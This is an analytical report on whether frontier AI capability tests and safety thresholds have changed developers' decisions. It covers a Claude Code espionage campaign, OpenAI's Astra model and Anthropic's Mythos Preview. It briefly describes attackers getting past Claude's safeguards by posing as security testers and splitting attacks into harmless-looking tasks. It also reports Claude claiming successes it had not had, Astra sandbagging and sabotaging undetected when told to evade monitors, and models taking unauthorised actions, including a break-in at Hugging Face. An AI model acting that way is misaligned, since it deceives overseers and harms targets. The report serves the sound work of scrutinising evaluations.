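In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to separate instances of Claude.

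Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and exploiting it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies such risks, told a U.S. House hearing that the attackers got the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. He also said that Claude often made up passwords or claimed successes it had not had, and that the attackers used no fundamentally new techniques.

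Anthropic did not name the version of Claude involved. It was probably released before Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out on 29 September, after the investigation had begun. The table compares what Anthropic had reported about the likely models with what it later reported about Sonnet 4.5. The sources are Anthropic's May 2025 system card, its *Claude 4.1 System Card* and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*.

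| Model | Selected hacking results | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May) | Solved 2 of 4 network challenges; generally beat an older model on three simulated networks | No "catastrophically risky capabilities" |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May) | Solved 1 of 4 network challenges; not tried on the simulated networks | No "catastrophically risky capabilities" |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August) | Took only some of the tests; solved 18 of 35 public challenges, against 16 for Opus 4 | Small improvement on Opus 4 |
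| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) | Best Claude model so far on most tests; captured nothing important on five simulated networks | "Critical gap" in mostly autonomous attacks |

When Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in November, some readers on an online forum argued that the Sonnet 4.5 card had understated the danger. The card cited feedback from Anthropic's red teamers that the model could not conduct "mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". Yet an earlier and probably weaker model had just done most of the work in that campaign.

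The argument is persuasive about "mostly-autonomous". Sonnet 4.5 did at least as well as earlier Claude models on almost all the hacking tests, so it could presumably have done what the attackers' model did, and 80% to 90% is "mostly" in the ordinary sense. Anthropic may have meant something stricter, such as carrying out an entire attack without human approval. The argument is weaker about "advanced", because the attackers relied mainly on common open-source tools. But as one forum reader pointed out, a model can do damage without advanced skills if many targets are easy to break into.

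Sonnet 4.5's failure on five simulated networks is also compatible with the attackers' success, because a small test can miss a success rate that is high enough for an attacker. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into any given network. An evaluator who tries it on five networks will see no successes 59% of the time. An attacker with 30 targets will get into at least one 96% of the time, and into three on average. Anthropic gave the model five tries at each network, but extra tries add little if the same obstacle stops it every time.

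The attackers may also have had better software than the evaluators. In May, Anthropic tested Opus 4 on simulated networks with a specialised set of attack tools. It tested Sonnet 4.5 with only an ordinary command line on a standard hacking system, reasoning that the models had improved enough to manage without the specialised tools. The attackers built their own framework for running many copies of Claude. Testing Sonnet 4.5 without comparable software was a weakness, because a state-sponsored group can afford to build it.

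Under the four conditions, the campaign is not a confirmed miss. Anthropic had tested its models for network attacks, and the attackers used a public product without retraining it. But in the May system card, Anthropic ruled out only catastrophic abilities, and it had no formal threshold for hacking. Breaking into a handful of organisations doesn't contradict that conclusion, although one danger Anthropic described in the card was elite attackers running many more operations in parallel. The claim about Sonnet 4.5 was specific enough to be disproved and was probably wrong, but the attackers probably used a different model.

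Anthropic had already detected the campaign when it published the Sonnet 4.5 card. Either the card's writers did not know about it, or they did not think it contradicted their conclusion. In the company's defence, its evaluations had shown hacking ability doubling in six months, and shortly before disclosing the campaign it cited this result to argue that AI had become useful to hackers.

Nearly all the evidence about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and an AI expert at Meta disputed its account, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. If Claude did less of the work than Anthropic estimated, the forum argument is weaker. Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty by naming the model and testing it on the same simulated networks with software like the attackers'.

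### Other cases from 2025 and 2026

Better evidence that tests underestimate models comes from evaluators who retested models after release. The UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular reran some of their private hacking tests on models released up to November 2025, with much larger budgets. The institute allowed 50 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and added a tool to help the models keep track of their earlier work. Both older and newer models were substantially more capable than they had seemed.

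The larger budget also raised the estimated speed of progress. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks doubled every 67 to 91 days, but with 50 million it doubled every 40 to 50 days, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A developer that relied on the smaller budget would have expected more time to prepare than it had.

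These results meet three of the four conditions because the institute had tested the ability and then found more of it in the same models without retraining them. But a low score is not a finding that an ability is absent, so the results count as a miss only if someone had used the lower scores to clear a model. Evaluators can often anticipate this problem. The UK AI Security Institute recommends treating a score as a lower bound if it is still rising with the budget when the test stops.

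Later attacks are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, criminals, political activists and other states were using AI in much the same way as the Chinese group. One criminal stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Anyone could also download software that did much of what the Chinese group's own tools had done.

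Some of these abilities may therefore have come from better tools. Anthropic reported that the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but each of those names covers several versions with different test results, so nobody outside the company can compare an attack with the claims in the system card. Developers could easily fix this by naming the exact version in every report of misuse.

Other developers have published too little for anyone to identify a miss. Meta said it tested its Llama 4 models for help with biological weapons and hacking, but did not share the results. Amazon did some testing of its Nova models and did not share results either. If an outsider found a dangerous ability in one of these models, it would not count as a miss, because the developer never reported that the ability was absent. Counting misses therefore makes the companies that disclose least look better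 than they should. An outsider's test of such a model is better treated as its first public evaluation.

### The near miss with Claude Mythos Preview

In its *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it decided not to release generally, Anthropic acknowledged oversights that it discovered late in the evaluation. These oversights had put the company at risk of underestimating its models' capabilities and of trusting the monitoring of their written reasoning too much. Anthropic added that it was not confident it had found every problem of this kind.

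A bug in Anthropic's test software, which Anthropic described in the card, could have had this effect. It limited every model to 200,000 tokens of text at a time, including models that could handle a million, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on the market. Anthropic reran its tests of that model and updated the scores, but its conclusions stayed the same. If the new scores had crossed a threshold, the case would have met all four conditions for a missed capability.

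The results for Opus 4.6 also show how much the choice of software can matter. When asked to speed up a piece of code, the model made it run 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard software and 427 times faster with an experimental version. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equal to eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours, so the model fell short of the eight-hour mark with the standard software but passed the 40-hour mark with the experimental version. The difference did not affect Anthropic's decision, because most of these tests had already become too easy for its recent models.

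Anthropic deserves credit for finding the oversights and publishing them. But finding them late suggests that it may have missed others. If a company's checks catch 80% of such errors, they miss one for every four they catch, and if they catch only 20%, they miss four for every one they catch. Nobody knows the true percentage for any developer. A developer could estimate it by planting errors in its test software and counting how many its reviewers find.

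### Results that cannot be wrong

A capability found after release can show that a company's evaluation missed something only if the company had said what its results meant. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported their evaluations. He concluded that the companies mostly did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, implied that the models were safe.

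OpenAI reported that its o3 model did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. It concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why these results put the models below that threshold. Google DeepMind did not say what hacking score would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic called performance on simulated networks a key indicator of catastrophic risk, but reported only that Opus 4 had done "generally" better on them than an earlier model that had already passed two of the three networks.

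Stein-Perlman also argued that companies were not drawing out their models' full abilities. On a set of AI research tasks, a version of Claude scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it but had scored 0.51 when METR did, though Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that he had cherry-picked his examples because companies published too little for a systematic analysis, so the examples show that large underestimates happen but not how often.

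Since then, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) have addressed many of his complaints about reporting in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests that they drew up in consultation with 23 experts. Developers who follow it state which results would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, what would falsify their conclusions, and whether they wrote those conditions down beforehand. They also predict how models will perform in the near future. The checklist covers the reporting of tests, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still elicit a model's abilities badly.

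Anthropic's 2026 card for Mythos Preview is clearer in places than the reports Stein-Perlman criticised, because it gives both the threshold for concern and the actual result. In one trial, PhD biologists used the model to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Anthropic said it would consider the result notable if they averaged fewer than 1.8 critical errors out of a possible 18. They averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for biologists who used Opus 4.6.

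The problem has grown in other areas. Anthropic wrote that its assessments of what models can do rely increasingly on subjective judgement. It also found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could help novices make known biological or chemical weapons. It applied strong safeguards anyway, as it had with earlier models, so a missed capability matters less in this area.

### The missing denominator

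Even with a complete list of misses, we could not tell how reliable the tests are. To calculate an error rate, we would also need the number of times evaluators reported an ability absent, which nobody publishes.

A short record without misses is weak evidence, as is a short record without disasters. If developers released 20 models after null results and nobody found a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, since $(1-0.14)^{20}$ is about 5%.

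This upper limit assumes that every miss becomes known. Attackers have reason to keep a useful ability secret, and some abilities may go unnoticed because nobody tries to use them. The upper limit doubles to about 28% if only half the misses become known, and rises to about 56% if only a quarter do.

The calculation also treats the 20 releases as independent, which they are not. Developers often reuse the same tests on successive models, so one bad assumption in those tests could make many null results wrong. Twenty releases tested in the same way may provide little more evidence than a few.

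The UK AI Security Institute has one of the longest public records of testing. It began testing frontier models in November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and had tested more than 30 by December 2025, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). If it had cleared 30 models and nobody had later found a capability it missed, the miss rate could still be about 9.5%. But the number tested can't be used as the number cleared, because the tests did find advanced capabilities, with models far surpassing PhD-level experts in some areas of chemistry and biology.

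How low the miss rate must be depends on what a developer does with a null result. In the worked example about choosing safeguards, the developer should drop them only if a cleared model has less than a 4.4% chance of being dangerous. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low, the developer would need about 66 consecutive null results with no misses, and would have to be sure of discovering any miss. Few developers will release that many models before they have to replace their tests.

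### How many misses would be too many

Evaluators could get better evidence by deliberately looking for capabilities they missed. They could choose 20 null results before anyone knew whether they were right, and pay outside experts to try to overturn each one after release. The experts would need a fixed period and about the budget of a serious attacker. Because the number of null results tested would be known, evaluators could estimate how often they miss a capability, and fewer misses would go undiscovered.

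At the example's 4.4% threshold, four or more misses in 20 would be strong evidence that null results do not justify dropping safeguards, because a true miss rate of 4.4% would produce that many only about 1% of the time. Three misses would be suggestive, since the same rate would produce three or more about 6% of the time.

Some missed capabilities should count for more than others. Missing a model's ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon is more worrying than missing its ability to solve an unexpectedly hard hacking puzzle. A miss also does more damage to the case for testing if the evaluators did everything they thought necessary. If they used large budgets, tried several kinds of software and stopped only when the score levelled off, but an ordinary user found the ability within a week, it would be hard to blame the miss on poor elicitation.

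A defender can reply that misses are a reason to build better tests. This is often right. In the UK institute's experiments, for example, larger budgets revealed abilities that smaller ones had missed. But whoever proposes a better test should run it on the older models that the previous test misjudged and show that it would have caught the missed abilities. They should also show that it does not flag nearly every model, since a test that flags everything would have caught those abilities too.

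The better test also has to be worth its cost. The institute's larger budget allowed 20 times as many tokens per attempt as the smaller one, and a developer could spend the money for those extra tokens on safeguards instead. Companies have already released models on the basis of the weaker tests. If a better test finds a capability that a weaker one missed, the developer should reconsider both the safeguards on that model and the way it tests the next one.

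## Whether thresholds have forced companies to act

A safety framework is supposed to make a developer act when tests find a dangerous ability in a model or cannot rule one out. The threshold binds if the developer then takes a burdensome step that it would not otherwise have taken. The table lists the main threshold decisions since May 2025. In most of them, the tests could not rule out the dangerous ability but did not show that the model had it.

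| Date | Developer and threshold | What the tests showed | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, known biological and chemical weapons | Ability not ruled out | Switched on ASL-3 safeguards |
| Mid-2025 | OpenAI, biology ("High") | Ability not ruled out | Added safeguards |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind, alerts for hacking and biology | Model near the threshold, or possibly at it | Sped up work on safeguards |
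| February 2026 | OpenAI, hacking ("High") | OpenAI "treated" the model as High | Added safeguards |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, hacking ("Critical") | Ability not ruled out | Paused some work on Astra |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, hacking ("Critical") | Ability shown, in OpenAI's judgement | Released Astra two days later with limits |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, novel biological weapons | Below the threshold, in Anthropic's judgement | Kept the safeguards for the lower threshold |

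The first of these decisions followed from a rule about uncertainty. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed this threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. It had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, so it switched them on. Besides the filters against weapons questions, they included more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, so that a thief would struggle to copy such a large file unnoticed.

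OpenAI recalled in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it set out plans for stronger safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology. In July it began treating a new product, ChatGPT agent, as High, though it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice do severe harm. When Gemini models set off Google DeepMind's early-warning alerts in 2025, the company put more work into safeguards but published little about how well they worked.

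OpenAI also says that it first "treated" a model as having High hacking ability in February 2026. That word leaves it unclear whether its tests had shown the ability. OpenAI has strengthened its hacking safeguards with each release since.

### The zone of ambiguity

In biology, passing the quick tests no longer showed whether Anthropic's models posed a low or high risk. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

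An example with illustrative numbers shows how an easy test produces this result. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model could help a novice make a weapon. Suppose also that a quick test of biological knowledge would be passed by 99% of models that could help and 60% of models that could not, because a model can know a lot of biology and still be little use to a novice in a laboratory. If the model fails the test, the chance that it could help drops below 1%, and the developer has little reason to worry. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 29%.

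A 29% chance is more than enough to justify safeguards, because the developer in the earlier worked example should add them whenever the chance is above 4.4%. But a government that wants firm evidence before it restrains a whole industry is unlikely to act on a 29% chance.

The test also becomes less informative as models improve. If 99% of harmless models pass too, the chance of danger stays at 20% after a pass. The model then stays in the zone until someone builds a harder test or runs a trial with people. In February 2026, nine months after Anthropic switched on the safeguards, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the company's policy, wrote that it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected models to stay in this position for a long time.

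### Safeguards adopted as a precaution

If Anthropic would have put the ASL-3 safeguards on Opus 4 regardless of what the tests found, the tests made no difference to that decision. Some evidence suggests it would have, since Anthropic gave two reasons for acting early that do not depend on how Opus 4 scored. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started implementing the safeguards when its latest model did not need them, because it expected that later models might. Anthropic also said that acting early let it test and refine the protections before they were needed.

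However, Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day and left it under the older ASL-2 standard. If Anthropic had decided to protect every new model regardless of its abilities, it would have treated the two the same. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons. So the tests probably influenced which model got the safeguards first, although a forecast had led Anthropic to build them.

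The promise attached to the threshold may have mattered more than the tests did. Karnofsky believes that, without something very similar to the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to trick into helping with weapons. Much of the work was coordination. Engineers had to build filters into the company's products, someone had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and other companies that sold access to the models had to run the same filters. Karnofsky was unsure whether the result was worth the effort. But if he is right that Anthropic would not have done this otherwise, the threshold did force the company to act.

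That only partly supports testing. A company could get similar discipline from a promise that doesn't depend on a test, such as putting the filters on every model it releases after a certain date, though some of those models would be harmless and wouldn't need them.

A company removing safeguards after a good evaluation result would be stronger evidence that results matter. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust Opus 4's safeguards if it concluded that the model was below the threshold, but by February 2026 it had instead spent nine months improving them.

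### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High threshold. For models that reach the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release them. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the company had not worked out how it would respond to Critical abilities, which it had to do in August 2026.

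After a few days of tests on Astra, and with advice from experts, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and announced this the next day. It said it was isolating its test environments, strengthening protection of the model's weights and monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security rules. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

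By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests and rated Astra Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware, run by the security company Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack scenarios, also run by Irregular, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
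| Attacks on software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how programs function without their source code, in four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thought memory might have inflated this score. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

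The most direct evidence came from attacks on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not give Astra any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to find new flaws in the browser and combine them into an attack that ran commands on the computer. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke the operating system's defences within 12 hours.

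OpenAI still had to use judgement in deciding whether the model had reached the Critical level. One way to reach it is to develop attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and OpenAI described two such targets in detail. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. This is still the clearest case in the record of tests showing an ability rather than failing to rule it out, because a model cannot break into the current version of a browser by remembering the answer to a test question.

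OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. At first, most users could use it for defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, but not for writing attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI planned to give trusted security professionals more access later. OpenAI also added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions when it uses tools and can stop the model.

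OpenAI itself judged that these safeguards reduced the risk enough. It also acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected.

### How much of the delay came from the evaluation

OpenAI was already slowing down before it reached its conclusion about Astra. In July its models broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists delayed training runs among the company's responses. Axios reported that an OpenAI engineer, speaking at a security conference in the week of the Astra announcement, said the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

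OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for the slowdown. Together with OpenAI's later accounts, it lets us roughly separate the two reasons.

| Step | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in training models meant for release | Break-in |
| Pause in Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | Astra's test results, on top of changes after the break-in |
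| Monitoring of all Astra use that involves tools | Astra's test results |
| Delay of the largest training run until 28 August | Both |
| Limits on hacking work at release | Astra's test results |

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). This is hard to reconcile with its September statement, which says the two-week pause followed the break-in and was meant to secure its training systems. The comment to reporters may describe the safeguards as a whole more accurately than it describes the pause.

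OpenAI had not released Astra by 7 August and released it 27 days later, so the evaluation's announced finding cannot have delayed the release by more than about four weeks. Nobody outside the company knows when it had planned to release Astra. If the security work that followed the break-in would have lasted until late August anyway, the finding delayed the release by only a few days, or not at all.

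The limits on what customers could do are easier to attribute to the evaluation. Nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face, so the break-in gave OpenAI reason to control the models better, but not much reason to stop customers from writing attacks. OpenAI already restricted hacking help from its High models, but it tightened the restrictions for Astra and accepted that they would interrupt some legitimate work. The Critical threshold therefore probably did restrict access to Astra, even if it had little effect on the release date.

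### When a finding would force a pause

Thresholds can also affect the tests. Under Anthropic's old policy, the higher thresholds covered models that could substantially help state weapons programmes or dramatically speed up AI progress. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross them within two years. The required security was so demanding that he saw no way to meet it in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something nearly as drastic.

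Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have severely damaged the company. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, though he was not impartial.

A threshold that forces a company to act also gives the company a reason to avoid a positive result. The more the company stands to lose from a positive result, the less an outsider should trust a negative result from the company's own tests. The pressure to report a negative result is greatest when the evidence is ambiguous. An outside evaluator with no stake in the launch would help, if the company gave it enough access.

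In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the implied promise to pause on its own if it could not keep the risk low. Karnofsky expected this to make honest risk reports easier to write, because admitting to a high risk would no longer trigger a pause. That may well be true, but the change also means that a finding of high risk obliges Anthropic to do less.

Karnofsky also predicted that no leading AI company, acting alone, would pause or significantly slow development because of this sort of policy. Six months later, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and cited its framework. The delay was at most four weeks and was partly due to a break-in. Whether it refutes his prediction depends on whether it counts as significant, and he did not say how long a delay would have to be.

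### The charge that thresholds move before they bind

Critics can point to several changes that came at convenient times. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that would soon apply to the model. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. Karnofsky later wrote that some people at the company had understood the goal as stopping even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal he thought unrealistic in the time available. This makes the change more reasonable, but it also supports the critics' point that Anthropic changed a standard it might not have met.

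OpenAI had revised its own framework a month earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards. The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so this change was partly a rewording. OpenAI loosened the framework more clearly by saying it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. When it released Astra, it relied on its safeguards rather than this exception.

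Anthropic's removal of the implied pause is the most serious example, because it came before the company had to decide whether to keep an expensive promise. Anthropic blamed ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security requirements that no company could meet alone. It also said the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. Karnofsky said he had been pushing for the change for about a year, that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that waiting until the last moment would have looked worse.

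A reader could accept all of these serious reasons and still conclude that the threshold did not bind. A promise does not constrain a company that withdraws it when keeping it would be too burdensome, even if withdrawing it is wise. The reasons matter more for deciding what to blame. Better tests could reduce the ambiguity, but they would not make the security achievable or stop rivals from carrying on.

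Some changes have made the frameworks stricter. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its framework because its models were reaching levels it had mostly defined in 2023. The measures it has described since then add requirements, such as safety cases and a review before each stage of development. So a revision alone does not show that a framework has been weakened. But frequent revisions do make it harder to tell what a threshold will require by the time a model reaches it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, lists four further versions between April and July.

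### What a record of thresholds that never bind would look like

Suppose that over two or three years, models approached or crossed half a dozen thresholds, and each time the developer either did only what it had already planned or relaxed the rule first. That would be strong evidence that thresholds never force companies to act.

Events in 2025 and 2026 do not fit this description. If Karnofsky is right about the filters, the ASL-3 threshold is a counterexample, and the limits on Astra are probably another. A critic could reply that companies describe their own motives too favorably. To be convincing, the critic would need evidence that the companies had planned the same safeguards anyway, such as internal schedules from before the tests.

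The evidence much better supports the narrower criticism that thresholds constrain companies only when the burden of complying is moderate. Anthropic said it had implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost, and Astra reached the market within four weeks. The commitment that might have stopped a company for years disappeared before any model triggered it. But this pattern rests on very few cases, and the companies chose most of the thresholds themselves.

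The same companies have accepted long interruptions for other reasons. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions in two incidents. According to Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it deceived users more than its predecessor and overstepped its instructions. Those tests measured the model's behaviour, not whether it had crossed a capability threshold. Companies are evidently willing to stop for a while, so competition alone does not explain why capability thresholds have caused such short delays.

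If a company held back a finished model for several months because of a capability threshold while its rivals kept releasing theirs, that would count against the narrower charge. The next case may come in biology. OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model is approaching the Critical level, at which it could help an expert create a new pathogen. It has published a provisional cutoff for each test, and Astra reached none of them.

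| What the model predicts | Astra's best score | OpenAI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Which altered virus shells, of a type used in gene therapy, will assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI set the first threshold with guidance from experts inside and outside the company, and based the other three partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It expects to change the thresholds as it learns more. Critics will have little reason to object if it changes one that every model is still well short of. But if a model passes 0.600 on the first test and OpenAI then raises that threshold, it should have to explain what it has learned about the test besides the fact that its model passed.

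## Whether results have changed decisions

Companies can act on a test result without having set a threshold for it, so weak thresholds don't show that testing is useless. To show that, a critic has to argue that the results don't affect what companies do. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, comes close to arguing this. In it, an adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns about the risk of human extinction from AI, wrote that no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to do anything. As far as the adviser knew, no company had blocked, postponed or constrained a model before release because of one.

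### Outside tests without legal force

According to the adviser, this is because evaluators' plans, such as Apollo Research's, depend on laws that nobody has passed. Without such laws, the adviser argued, companies decide whether and when evaluators get access and what evaluators may disclose. Insiders had told the adviser that evaluators who publicly criticised a company would lose their access.

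Readers of the essay disagreed. One listed existing laws (the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act and South Korea's framework law) and believed that evaluators had often helped to get such laws passed. The same reader cited US drug regulation as a precedent. In 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster, the government made drug companies prove that their products were safe and effective, which it could do partly because weaker rules were already in place. Another reader described a chicken-and-egg problem, in which legislators struggle to require tests that nobody yet knows how to run. A third thought that once evaluation organisations exist, a law only has to make a voluntary arrangement compulsory.

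The list shows that AI laws exist, but nobody in the exchange named the kind the adviser had in mind, under which a bad result stops a release. The Californian and New York laws make developers publish safety frameworks. Companies therefore have more to lose if they ignore their own policies, but they don't have to pass a test. The drug precedent is only partly encouraging, because it took a disaster to give the tests their power.

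The charge is also hard to check. Evaluators often work under confidentiality agreements, so a company could fix a problem that outsiders had found without the public hearing of it. If a company held back a model because of its own tests, that would refute the broader claim that results never change decisions, but not this charge, which is about whether outsiders can compel a company to act.

### What it takes to credit a test

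Four conditions should hold before anyone credits a decision to a test: the result came before the decision; the people who decided cited it, preferably at the time; they would have chosen differently without it; and no other event explains the choice.

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 shows why the last condition matters. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) attributed it to the break-in at Hugging Face, although OpenAI also had worrying test results for Astra by then.

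The third condition is usually the hardest to establish. With enough cases, an observer could estimate how often it holds. Suppose companies restrict 80% of models after an alarming result, and 20% of similar models without one. Then about a quarter of the restrictions that followed alarming results would have happened anyway, and the results account for the other three quarters. Nobody has the data to make this estimate for AI. Similar models would also be hard to find, because the ones that produce alarming results are usually the most capable.

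### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. In testing, the model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. Because this ability can help attackers break into software as well as help defenders repair it, Anthropic gave access only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity.

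Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had restricted the model "based on these findings", so by its own account the first two conditions are met.

The third also has good evidence, because developers almost always release their finished models. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz could name only one earlier model that its developer had at first kept from the public altogether, OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI held it back out of general caution because it did not know what the model might do.

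Holding the model back probably also lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a reply to a critic from autumn 2026, in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He was defending Anthropic's record while it prepared to sell shares to the public, so he had reason to stress the sacrifice.

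Counting from February overstates the delay, because the version staff began using on 24 February was an early one. The gap between the announcement on 7 April and a general release in June is eight to twelve weeks. That is still two to three times the longest delay that OpenAI's finding about Astra could have caused.

A company might also hold back a model because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone, or because "too dangerous to release" is good publicity. Leicht argued in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, when OpenAI's o1 was new, that developers benefit from frightening capability results because they make products look impressive. But the restrictions closely fit the hacking result. Anthropic chose partners that could repair software, limited what they could do with the model, and waited for safeguards against hacking before a wider release. A company that was only short of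 computing power would more likely have sold access to whoever paid most.

Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's account of what Mythos Preview could do because the company had publicly identified many flaws, the largest technology and security firms were cooperating, and a false claim would soon have backfired. These are good reasons to think the ability was real, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives. Mythos Preview is probably the best documented case of a capability result changing a release decision.

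This case gives little support for thresholds, however. Anthropic stated in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision. Assessing the model under that policy, it concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. A company that did only what the policy required could therefore have gone ahead with a general release.

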